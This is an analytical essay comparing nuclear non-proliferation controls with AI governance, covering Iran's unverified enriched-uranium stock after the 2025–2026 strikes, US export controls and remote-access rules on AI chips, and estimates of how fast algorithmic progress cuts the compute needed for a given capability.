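The bombs probably damaged the uranium less than the rest of Iran's nuclear program. An explosion can bury or scatter uranium, but it cannot put back the U-238 removed during enrichment. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the IAEA and Western governments believe most of the uranium enriched to 60% is intact. According to FDD, more than two-thirds of it was probably in the Isfahan tunnels. As the first strikes began, Iran told the IAEA that it had already taken "special measures" to protect its equipment and material, and promised to explain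 them later. It may have moved some of the uranium before the bombs fell.

Vice President JD Vance has argued that the surviving uranium matters less than the plants. Iran Herald's *JD Vance dismisses Iran's peace talks denial* reports that he said in a television interview that the goal was to destroy Iran's ability to enrich, "which has been destroyed". That fairly describes the three known plants, but it is less reassuring because Iran already has 60% enriched uranium, and a hidden plant would need only a small fraction of the lost capacity to enrich it further.

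### The agreement to dilute the stock

Iran had offered to dilute its 60% enriched uranium before the second war. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, told American media about the offer the day before the attack, according to *MoU Released by the US Says Enriched Uranium Will Be Downblended* (DeCamp, 2026), published on a site that campaigns against the war. The United States wanted the uranium removed from Iran.

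On 17 June 2026, Donald Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that was supposed to end the fighting. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) sets out the nuclear terms. Iran repeated its promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. The two governments agreed to settle what would happen to the enriched uranium, "with the minimum methodology to be down-blending [dilution] on site" under IAEA supervision. They left enrichment to a final agreement and gave themselves 60 days to negotiate it, with the option of extending. The United States promised relief from sanctions and soon licensed Iran to sell oil.

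Diluting the 60% uranium to 5% would take between five and six tonnes of natural uranium and produce about six tonnes of 5% uranium, roughly as much as Iran already had at that level. FDD objects that Iran could enrich the material again, with most of the enrichment work already done. The brief recommends destroying the uranium or, failing that, sending it to an IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan.

Exporting the uranium would be safer than diluting it, but Iran has refused. Dilution can be reversed, but it would still help. Enriching the diluted uranium to weapons grade would take many more working centrifuges than enriching 60% uranium, and Iran has just lost its main enrichment plants. Six tonnes of diluted uranium would also be harder to move secretly than 441 kg of 60% uranium. Davenport favours dilution for these near-term reasons and suggests that Iran could then export the diluted uranium,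 sell it, or store it above ground under constant IAEA supervision.

None of this has happened, because inspectors have not reached the uranium. The ceasefire broke down about two weeks after the announcement, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. In late June an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there was no plan to give inspectors access to the attacked sites, and that a final agreement would have to settle the question of access. The 60 days ended in August without a final agreement.

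By October Vance wanted more than dilution, telling Reuters that Iran must also make a "meaningful" cut in its enrichment capacity, according to Bogage (2026), in *Exclusive-In interview, US Vice President Vance says Iran must cut enrichment*. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the capacity no longer existed, unless he meant the capacity Iran would be allowed to rebuild. At the end of the month he proposed direct talks in a letter to Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. Iran's foreign minister called the letter positive but saw no need to meet. On 12 November Trump said that the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to concentrate on domestic matters, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

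Vance is still pursuing the issue. On 3 December he met Qatari and Emirati officials at the White House to coordinate messages to Tehran, and the next day Pezeshkian said Iran was still ready for dialogue. The Jerusalem Post's *JD Vance coordinates diplomatic outreach to Iran through Qatar, UAE* describes these contacts as an effort to end the war, though the Arms Control Association considers the war to have ended in June.

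### What inspectors can no longer establish

Once inspectors have counted a stock of nuclear material, they use seals, cameras and repeat visits to confirm that nothing has changed, so they do not have to start again each time. They call this continuity of knowledge, and they lost it in Iran in June 2025. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) recounts that on 1 September 2026 the IAEA reported it could not establish the size, composition or location of Iran's stock. The latest figure anyone has, 440.9 kg, is now almost 18 months old.

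A new count might not settle the matter either. About 42 kg of 60% uranium contains one significant quantity, so a tenth of the stock is slightly more than one bomb's worth. If inspectors returned and found a tenth missing, Iran could say the bombing had destroyed it or buried it out of reach, and the inspectors would have to dig through collapsed tunnels to check.

The agency's next report, on 13 November, focused on an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has visited. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. The IAEA wrote that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran is thought to keep most of its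 60% uranium.

Satellite images show regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance. The IAEA first raised this with Iran in February and asked again in November for access to count the uranium. The Arms Control Association presumes the agency is worried that Iran might be moving uranium towards the plant. The images can't confirm that because they don't show what the vehicles are carrying, and people might drive to a bombed tunnel for many other reasons.

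Governments have been slow to act on these reports. The board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, but repeatedly put off reporting this to the UN Security Council in the hope that Iran would cooperate. In September 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed a resolution to report the breach, arguing that waiting had achieved nothing (UK Government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). The board adopted the resolution 15 months after its finding. Russia and China then joined Iran in a statement that full inspections must wait until attacks and threats of attack end. Both countries can veto any action by the Council, a protection for violators that Baruch had wanted to remove.

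Iran's explanation for keeping inspectors out is partly self-serving, but it has some merit. Its mission in Vienna complained that nobody had guaranteed attackers would not use what inspectors learned, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). A list of the uranium's exact locations would be as useful to an air force as to an inspector, so a government that expects more bombing has a reason to withhold it even if it is not building a weapon.

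### Whether the uranium is still what matters most

The memorandum fits the claim that material matters most, because the enriched uranium stock was the only part of the nuclear programme for which the two governments agreed on a technical remedy. But they may have chosen the stock because it was the easiest part to settle. Iran had already offered to dilute it, and the right to enrich was much harder to resolve.

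If Iran also lost its 60% uranium, it would need many more centrifuges to start from low-enriched uranium and, if it lost that too, a new plant to make hexafluoride. That would take longer and give foreign intelligence agencies more to notice. With the 60% stock, one small hidden plant might be enough. Removing the uranium would therefore probably set Iran back more over the next year or two than anything else its opponents could still do. Over ten years it would matter less, because people who know how to build centrifuges could replace both the plants and the stock.

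This case also supports the rival explanation, that states hold back because they choose to. By June 2025 Iran had the knowledge, the plants and uranium one short step from weapon grade, yet the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. A shortage of material cannot explain that, but inspection may explain part of it. Inspectors visited regularly and would probably have noticed enrichment to 90%, and Iran had reason to fear an attack if they did.

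Iran has now been attacked, and the inspectors have left. In November Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former adviser to Iran's supreme leader, said that Iran might enrich to 90% for propulsion, though this was not an official decision. Stephen N R, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, found no verified evidence that Iran had used the absence of inspectors to advance towards a weapon. Iran's leaders may still be choosing not to, or the uranium may be stuck underground while American and Israeli intelligence watch the entrances. Work on a weapon may also have begun at a site nobody is monitoring.

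## AI chips as a scarce material

The chips used to train an AI model are the input most like fissile material. A factory has to make them, each is in only one place at a time, and customs officers can stop them at a border. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, and several proposals would have governments track them much as the IAEA tracks plutonium.

### Why training takes so many chips

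A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a program guesses the next fragment of a text, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. It does this for trillions of fragments. A common rule of thumb gives the total work:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of text fragments

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion fragments of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and real training runs reach perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, a single H100 would take about 475 years to train the model, and 10,000 would take less than three weeks.

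Leading developers now train much larger models than that. Elon Musk's company xAI opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024 with 100,000 H100s. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so together they draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling.

Few companies can make such chips. Nvidia designs most of them, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. In this respect chips are easier to control than enrichment. A small American team learned to build centrifuges in little more than a year, whereas no country can yet make the most advanced AI chips by itself.

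### The case for controlling compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the argument that most later proposals build on. Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, and that one person's use of them doesn't reduce what is available to others. Compute, the computing power that chips supply, differs in four ways. It is detectable, because large-scale training needs thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to hand over. It is quantifiable, because officials can measure it and check what companies report. And a small number of firms dominate the supply.

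A large AI data centre is as conspicuous as the Oak Ridge plants were, and far easier to find than a centrifuge plant small enough to fit in a cafeteria. The activity inside is harder to detect, because a satellite image cannot show whether the owner is training a new model or running an old one for customers. Enrichment plants pose a similar problem, since the same machines can make reactor fuel or weapon material.

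Sastry and colleagues thought governments could use compute to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets to develop it, and enforce rules. Their examples included an international register of AI chips, compulsory reports from cloud companies about large training runs, and hardware that will start a risky run only if several parties agree. Not all nineteen authors favoured every example, and some of the technical ideas still needed basic research.

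They also listed weaknesses. Better algorithms reduce the compute a developer needs, and a specialised model can be dangerous without using much compute. Controls also give buyers a reason to smuggle chips or make their own. The group wanted governments to leave small-scale computing alone and to regularly review which chips they restrict.

A year later, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) took the comparison with fissile material further in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under what they call "compute security", governments would track high-end AI chips and stop smugglers from supplying them to dangerous buyers. Officials would monitor shipments and inventories, warn allies about suspicious orders, and check that owners had scrapped their obsolete chips. Software built into the chips could report their location.

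Hendrycks and colleagues expect the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, and they want chip controls mainly to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small pariah states. Chip controls seem poorly suited to that purpose, because a terrorist group could download a model that someone else had trained, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The controls should work better against a government or company that wants to train its own leading models, and the United States has used them this way against China.

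### Chips and fissile material compared

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, which they call the linchpin of atomic power. But uranium ore is fairly common, and weapon material was scarce because it had to be enriched. Chips are also production equipment, like centrifuges. They don't become part of the model the way uranium becomes part of a bomb, so their owner can use them again for the next model.

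| Property | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount needed | Roughly 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of U-235 in HEU, for one bomb | Thousands to more than 100,000 for a large model, depending on how long the developer can wait |
| Shelf life | Decades or longer | A few years before newer chips leave them far behind |
| Civilian use | Some reactors and fuel plants | Ordinary businesses in most countries |
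| Remote use | Impossible | Customers can rent chips over the internet |
| Ease of counting | By weight, with errors that matter at large plants | By unit, but no agency counts them worldwide |
| Stable threshold | Yes, because the physics does not change | No, because chips, methods and rival models keep improving |

Someone with half the plutonium for a bomb cannot make one by taking longer, but a developer with half the chips can train the same model in twice the time. In the example above, 1,000 H100s would finish in just under six months. An inspector therefore cannot treat any fixed number of chips as the equivalent of one bomb's worth of plutonium. Kamel (2024) also points out in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* that as algorithms improve, the same compute produces a better model, so any equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity would be "a moving target".

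AI chips become obsolete quickly, which helps the people trying to control them. Plutonium stolen in the 1990s would still be usable in a bomb, while chips smuggled five years ago are now far behind the best. Smugglers have to keep delivering new chips to make a lasting difference, although a model trained on smuggled chips still exists after the chips are obsolete.

Chips should also be easier to count than plutonium in a large plant, because they come in whole units, like the fuel in a small research reactor. But they are small and emit no radiation that border detectors could pick up. No treaty requires governments to declare how many chips they have, so inspectors would have no national accounts to check.

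### Four years of changing rules

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which advanced chips companies may export. Its rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so they apply to TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The main changes below come from two law firms' summaries, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

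| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS begins expanding its limits on advanced chips and chip-making equipment for China |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce that system |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider some advanced chip sales to China case by case |
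| May 2026 | BIS confirms that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licences |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

The first rules had loopholes. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, a history by the Washington think tank CSIS, officials relied too heavily on the speed at which chips exchange data, which manufacturers could adjust or understate. They also underestimated how much a developer could do with many slower chips. That workaround has no nuclear counterpart, since no quantity of low-enriched uranium makes a practical bomb without further enrichment.

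Buyers also evaded the export controls. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes Chinese AI companies that got restricted chips through intermediaries, and one, iFlytek, that rented access to them. It adds that other blacklisted buyers, including China's top nuclear weapons laboratory, had found ways around the controls. Because smuggled sales go unreported, nobody knows how many chips have reached China this way.

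Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse to license sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) now lets officials approve these sales if the exporter meets certain conditions. An American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, the buyer must screen its remote users, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. The chip must also score below 21,000 on total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of processing speed.

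In January, BIS changed its policy on the H200 because the administration had decided that limited sales were compatible with keeping the American lead, although the chip was as powerful as before. A limit that depends on such a judgement is much less firm than the IAEA's significant quantities, which have stayed the same for decades. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that the new policy gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have and makes the rules harder to enforce. For example, officials who find an H200 in China can no longer assume that someone smuggled it.

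### Renting chips abroad

Advanced chips, unlike plutonium, can be used remotely. Until last month, a company that could not buy them could legally rent as many as it could pay for, while the chips stayed in another country and only the results crossed the border. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network did not count as an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

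TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how a company called Megaspeed built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented the capacity to Chinese technology companies. Renting was simpler than smuggling for companies that the export rules barred from buying the chips.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide significant compute to companies that are based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is based there. "Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, and BIS adds together data centres that work as a single system. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February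 2027, to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

At the January ceiling of 21,000 TPP per chip, 12 million TPP is about 570 chips. Colossus had more than a hundred times that when it opened. But a data centre just below the limit could train the 100-billion-weight model from the example above in seven or eight months, if it too ran at 40% of its peak speed. The rule is therefore likely to hinder companies that want to train the largest models much more than those training smaller ones.

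Enforcing the rule will be harder than enforcing a ban on shipments, because exporters have to know who will use the chips after delivery. Khan's buyers used front companies and false declarations to get centrifuge parts, and someone renting computing power can do the same. The rule also covers chips that are put to a different use later, so a data centre that was lawful when it opened can become unlawful when it signs a new customer. Safeguards inspectors face a similar problem with declared enrichment plants, but they can visit the plants, and a country that switches to producing weapon-grade uranium risks leaving traces for them to find.

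The American government was divided over the rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which is unusual for a Commerce Department rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told *The Wall Street Journal* that Commerce had resisted until the White House forced it to publish. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied President Trump for loose controls. He argued that American companies competing abroad would help hold back Chinese rivals. Like the Western suppliers who sold equipment for Pakistan's centrifuges, chip companies lose sales when controls work.

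### What a cut-off might do to Chinese developers

The best early evidence of how much chips matter comes from two Chinese AI companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes unnamed people familiar with their plans. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model in November but missed the date, and one source said the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

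If compute alone set Moonshot's pace, a doubling of the time between its major models would mean that at least half of its compute comes from abroad. Chips would then be a real constraint, even for a company with capable researchers and access to published methods. But losing access to them would slow Moonshot down rather than stop it. It might still release a major model about once a year, which is less dire than the title of The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* suggests.

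The evidence is also thin. Moonshot's estimate is an anonymously relayed forecast about a complete cut-off, which has not happened. Z.AI had already fallen behind when the rule took effect, partly because American companies had made it harder to train new models on their models' outputs. The price of renting one of Nvidia's newer chips, the B300, fell by 7% between the end of October and 24 November, to $7.19 an hour. A loss of Chinese customers could explain the fall, but a few weeks of prices are weak evidence.

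In the longer run, the effect depends on whether China can make enough good chips itself. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC with a 7-nanometre process, about two generations more advanced than American controls were meant to allow. CSIS treats this as the most dramatic sign that officials had underestimated Chinese industry. However, making one good phone processor is easier than making hundreds of thousands of AI chips cheaply and reliably. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) describes China's chips and the software that runs on them as still maturing, and reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

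Export controls may also speed up Chinese production, because they guarantee Chinese chipmakers a market among customers who cannot buy from Nvidia. The same could happen with centrifuges, since a government that cannot buy them has more reason to develop its own. But a country needs only enough centrifuges for a few bombs, while an AI developer has to keep up with rivals whose chips improve every year. A Chinese chip that matched the H100 today would still leave its users behind those rivals.

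### Bills before Congress

Congress may soon tighten the controls by law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the annual defence package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. The defence package has a good chance of becoming law, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

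The main measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would for at least 18 months ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation ahead of the H200. The time limit makes more sense for chips than it would for plutonium, because after 18 months Nvidia will probably be selling something better. Another of the bills, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check where exported chips are, much as Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. When lawmakers began moving the measures into the defence bill in July, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

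The November rule deals with renting indirectly, by controlling the chips that companies send to a data centre, because BIS's authority over the rental service itself is in doubt. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS that authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January.

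### Whether AI has a bottleneck at all

Critics of the nuclear comparison think all this effort is based on a mistake. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues that AI has far more ordinary uses than nuclear technology, that it has no input governments can withhold as they can withhold plutonium, and that its strategic value rises gradually, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not.

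The first objection is largely right. Controls on highly enriched uranium inconvenience a few reactor operators, most of whom could switch to another fuel. Chip controls affect cloud companies and their customers in places like Malaysia or Brazil who have nothing to do with China. Sastry and colleagues would reduce this burden by restricting only industrial quantities of data-centre chips, but ordinary businesses also use chips in those quantities.

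The essay overstates the difference on the second point. It describes nuclear technology as dependent on finite raw materials found in a few places, but fissile material is scarce because making it takes specialised plants, and advanced chips are scarce for the same reason. The essay is more persuasive in arguing that chip-making will not stay as concentrated as it is now. Chinese firms have strong commercial reasons to copy advanced chip-making, apart from any military ones, whereas few governments ever had a commercial reason to make weapon-grade uranium.

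The third objection can also support chip controls. If one per cent of the world's separated plutonium disappeared, whoever took it would have enough for about 700 bombs. If one per cent of the world's AI chips disappeared, whoever took them would have one per cent of the world's AI computing power, which is useful but less than a leading developer has. Chip controls can therefore let many chips through and still slow a rival down. But they cannot offer the reassurance that nuclear controls can, because a country with somewhat fewer chips can still have AI that is only somewhat less powerful.

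Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more practical objection in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. They see no equivalent in AI because the core techniques are well known and other countries can match the leaders within months. They accept export controls as a modest way to protect a national lead, but argue that these do little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, since anyone can download open-weight models only a few months behind the best.

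Moonshot knows the techniques and still expects to take twice as long without foreign chips, which suggests that Kapoor and Narayanan go too far in denying any physical bottleneck. Their estimate of the delay has held up better, since even Ahmed's figure is nine months. They also separate two aims that supporters of chip controls often combine: slowing a rival's training runs, which requires only that the rival be short of chips, and keeping a dangerous model from terrorists, which requires that nobody publish one.

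Kapoor and Narayanan add that governments built the nuclear control system once, but would have to rebuild one for AI every few years. Governments did revise the nuclear system, widening inspectors' powers after missing Iraq's programme, extending the rules on guarding material after 2001, and requiring export controls everywhere after the Khan network came to light. But the material that inspectors had to count stayed the same. American chip rules, by contrast, have changed direction several times in two years.

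Both essays accept that controls can give governments time, and discuss what governments would do with it. AI Frontiers favours standards for particular uses of AI, set by bodies like those that regulate medicines and aviation. Kapoor and Narayanan would use the time to prepare hospitals, schools and power companies for cyberattacks, and to improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders. They argue that a defence relying on a single bottleneck could fail all at once if someone found a much cheaper way to train models.

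## AI research methods as knowledge that spreads

An algorithmic insight is a method or design know-how that lets a developer get more AI capability from the same compute. Developers have been finding such insights for as long as they have trained models. The best-known example is the transformer, a design for language models that Google researchers published in 2017. Older models read a text one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with each other at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

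DeepMind researchers published another example in 2022. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. The researchers found that model size and the amount of text should grow in proportion, and that developers had been making their models too large for the compute they used. Anyone who heard this could use it in their next training run.

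### Why insights are hard to guard

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines what it would take to keep such methods secret. It draws on a workshop and interviews with 20 specialists in AI and security. A company can keep a model's weights on a few servers, but an insight is spread across code, design documents and messages. It is also in the heads of the many employees who need it to do their jobs, and who take that knowledge with them when they leave the office.

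Some insights are bulky, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. But the study found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Participants thought the idea behind the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Much of what nuclear weapon designers know is tacit, but AI researchers can often explain an insight to each other in a few sentences. In that respect, AI insights are more like the three concepts behind the hydrogen bomb than the skill of the people who built it.

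Someone who obtains a research insight, such as a training method, still needs chips, data and engineers to train a model with it, whereas a thief who has a model's weights can run the model straight away. Libya likewise struggled to use its centrifuge designs. But a capable developer can use a stolen method in every later model, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more valuable than any single model.

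The study sets out five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Ordinary precautions, such as disk encryption and more than a password to log in |
| 2 | A professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
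| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a disgruntled employee | Formal secrecy grades, monitoring of staff, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | A state agency using 100 specialists, a year and up to $10 million | Isolated networks, strict rules on foreign travel, reviews of what staff publish |
| 5 | A state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion | Shielded buildings, government-style vetting, no remote work, possibly living on site |

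The first two levels cost little, and a company could probably reach the third and still look like an ordinary company. The fifth would change how its researchers work. In the study's example, a researcher who prepares training data has a question about the training method. She doesn't know who works on it, so she sends her request through administrators who are not cleared for the technical content. Two people on the other side write a summary without the secrets, a security officer reviews it, and someone delivers it by hand. The buildings and the vetting could take years to arrange and might need the government's help.

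Such rules especially hamper AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from different areas. The Livermore physicists lost a lot of time in the 1960s to written questions and answers. The specialists RAND consulted mostly agreed that strong measures were necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether protecting the insights was worth the expense. Even the fifth level doesn't guarantee secrecy. The staff of wartime Los Alamos lived on a guarded site, and there were still Soviet spies among them.

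### What insights do to a limit on chips

Every insight reduces the number of chips needed for a given result. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, a figure that the largest training runs have probably passed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years:

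compute needed = 10²⁶ ÷ rᵗ

If the number of operations needed for a task falls by a factor of three each year, a task that starts at 10²⁶ operations needs about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years. If it falls by a factor of ten each year, the task needs 10²³. The table also shows how many H100 chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, could finish the task in three months.

| Time from now | Operations, threefold a year | H100s needed | Operations, tenfold a year | H100s needed |
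|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,500 | 10²⁴ | 320 |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 10²³ | 32 |

A data centre just under the limit in the American export rule of November 2026 would need more than ten years for this task today. After three years of threefold annual improvement, the same data centre would need less than five months. With tenfold annual improvement, it would need about four days. Officials who wanted to keep the ability out of reach would have to lower the limit every year.

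Nuclear inspectors do not have to deal with a yearly fall in the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. If that amount fell by two-thirds every year, the IAEA's significant quantity would drop from 8 kg to about 300 grams in three years. The world's separated plutonium would go from about 71,000 significant quantities to 1.9 million, even if no more were produced. A measurement error that could hide one bomb's worth of plutonium today could then hide enough for 27 bombs.

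The advantage an AI model gives depends partly on what rivals have, whereas a bomb is just as destructive if other countries have better ones. The compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the developers with the most chips can use the same research insights as their rivals to move further ahead. The spread of insights therefore undermines a policy of keeping a particular ability away from everyone more than it undermines a policy of preserving a lead.

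The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the usual example of insights making up for a shortage of chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several tests, despite using about a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. DeepSeek therefore had plenty of chips for developing the methods that let the final run use fewer.

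### How fast the requirement is falling

The threefold rate comes mainly from work that Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2024 on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That paper also cites an estimate that the price of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on a difficult science test fell about 3.2-fold a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a similar guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who knows of methods that outsiders don't.

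Newer estimates are higher. Most tests become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to compare models over a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability and difficulty. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family the models differ in size but share a training recipe, so the comparison shows how much ability extra compute buys. Ability at a fixed amount of compute rose by 0.297 units a year, and each unit of compute on a logarithmic scale bought 0.168, which gives:

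yearly fall in compute needed = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The plausible range runs from 1 to 50, mostly because the three families give different results. The two older ones imply a four- or fivefold fall a year, and the newest implies a fall of about twentyfold. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference.

The highest estimates, 16- to 60-fold a year, are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to advanced AI development. MIRI fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that needed the least training compute for their ability, and included gains from work done after the main training. This may overstate the progress, because newer models are more likely to have been trained on material resembling the tests. Many also use more compute when they answer,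 which isn't counted as training compute.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | A 10²⁶ task after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's work from 2024 | 2.7-fold | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Prices of open-weight models | 3.2-fold | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 5 × 10²³ |
| MIRI, low end | 16-fold | 2 × 10²² |
| MIRI, high end | 60-fold | 5 × 10²⁰ |

At the top rate, a single H100 could do the task in about two weeks, and no limit on chips could prevent that. At the lowest rate, finishing within a few months would still take more than 1,000 H100s.

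*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the high rates. The researchers used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score a developer could reach with a given amount of compute in the main training. On four of six tests, the limits they fitted to earlier models still held for later ones, with an error below 2%. The limit kept rising only in mathematics. The compute needed for a fixed ability may therefore be falling quickly for some abilities and hardly at all for others.

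It is also unclear how much of the progress consists of insights. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of it may come from better training data. That would make the progress easier to keep secret, since people can't pass on a huge dataset in conversation, though they could describe how to make one.

### Whether chips or methods matter more

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning rose with training compute, then divided the remaining variation among the release date, the developer and the individual model. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. The compute used to train the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while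 methods common to the whole industry became only 7.5 times more efficient.

Methods mattered much more among less capable models. The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among major developers, and about 8,000-fold once Mertens and colleagues included small ones. The 50-fold figure compares an early Google model with a small one from Nvidia. But Nvidia made its model by trimming a larger one and retraining it on the larger one's outputs, and the figure seems to leave out the compute used to train the original. A score of 15% is also low when the best model scored 85%, so neither figure provides much evidence about dangerous abilities.

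The two results are compatible. A developer needs a great many chips to build the best model in the world, but good methods let others build a mediocre one very cheaply.

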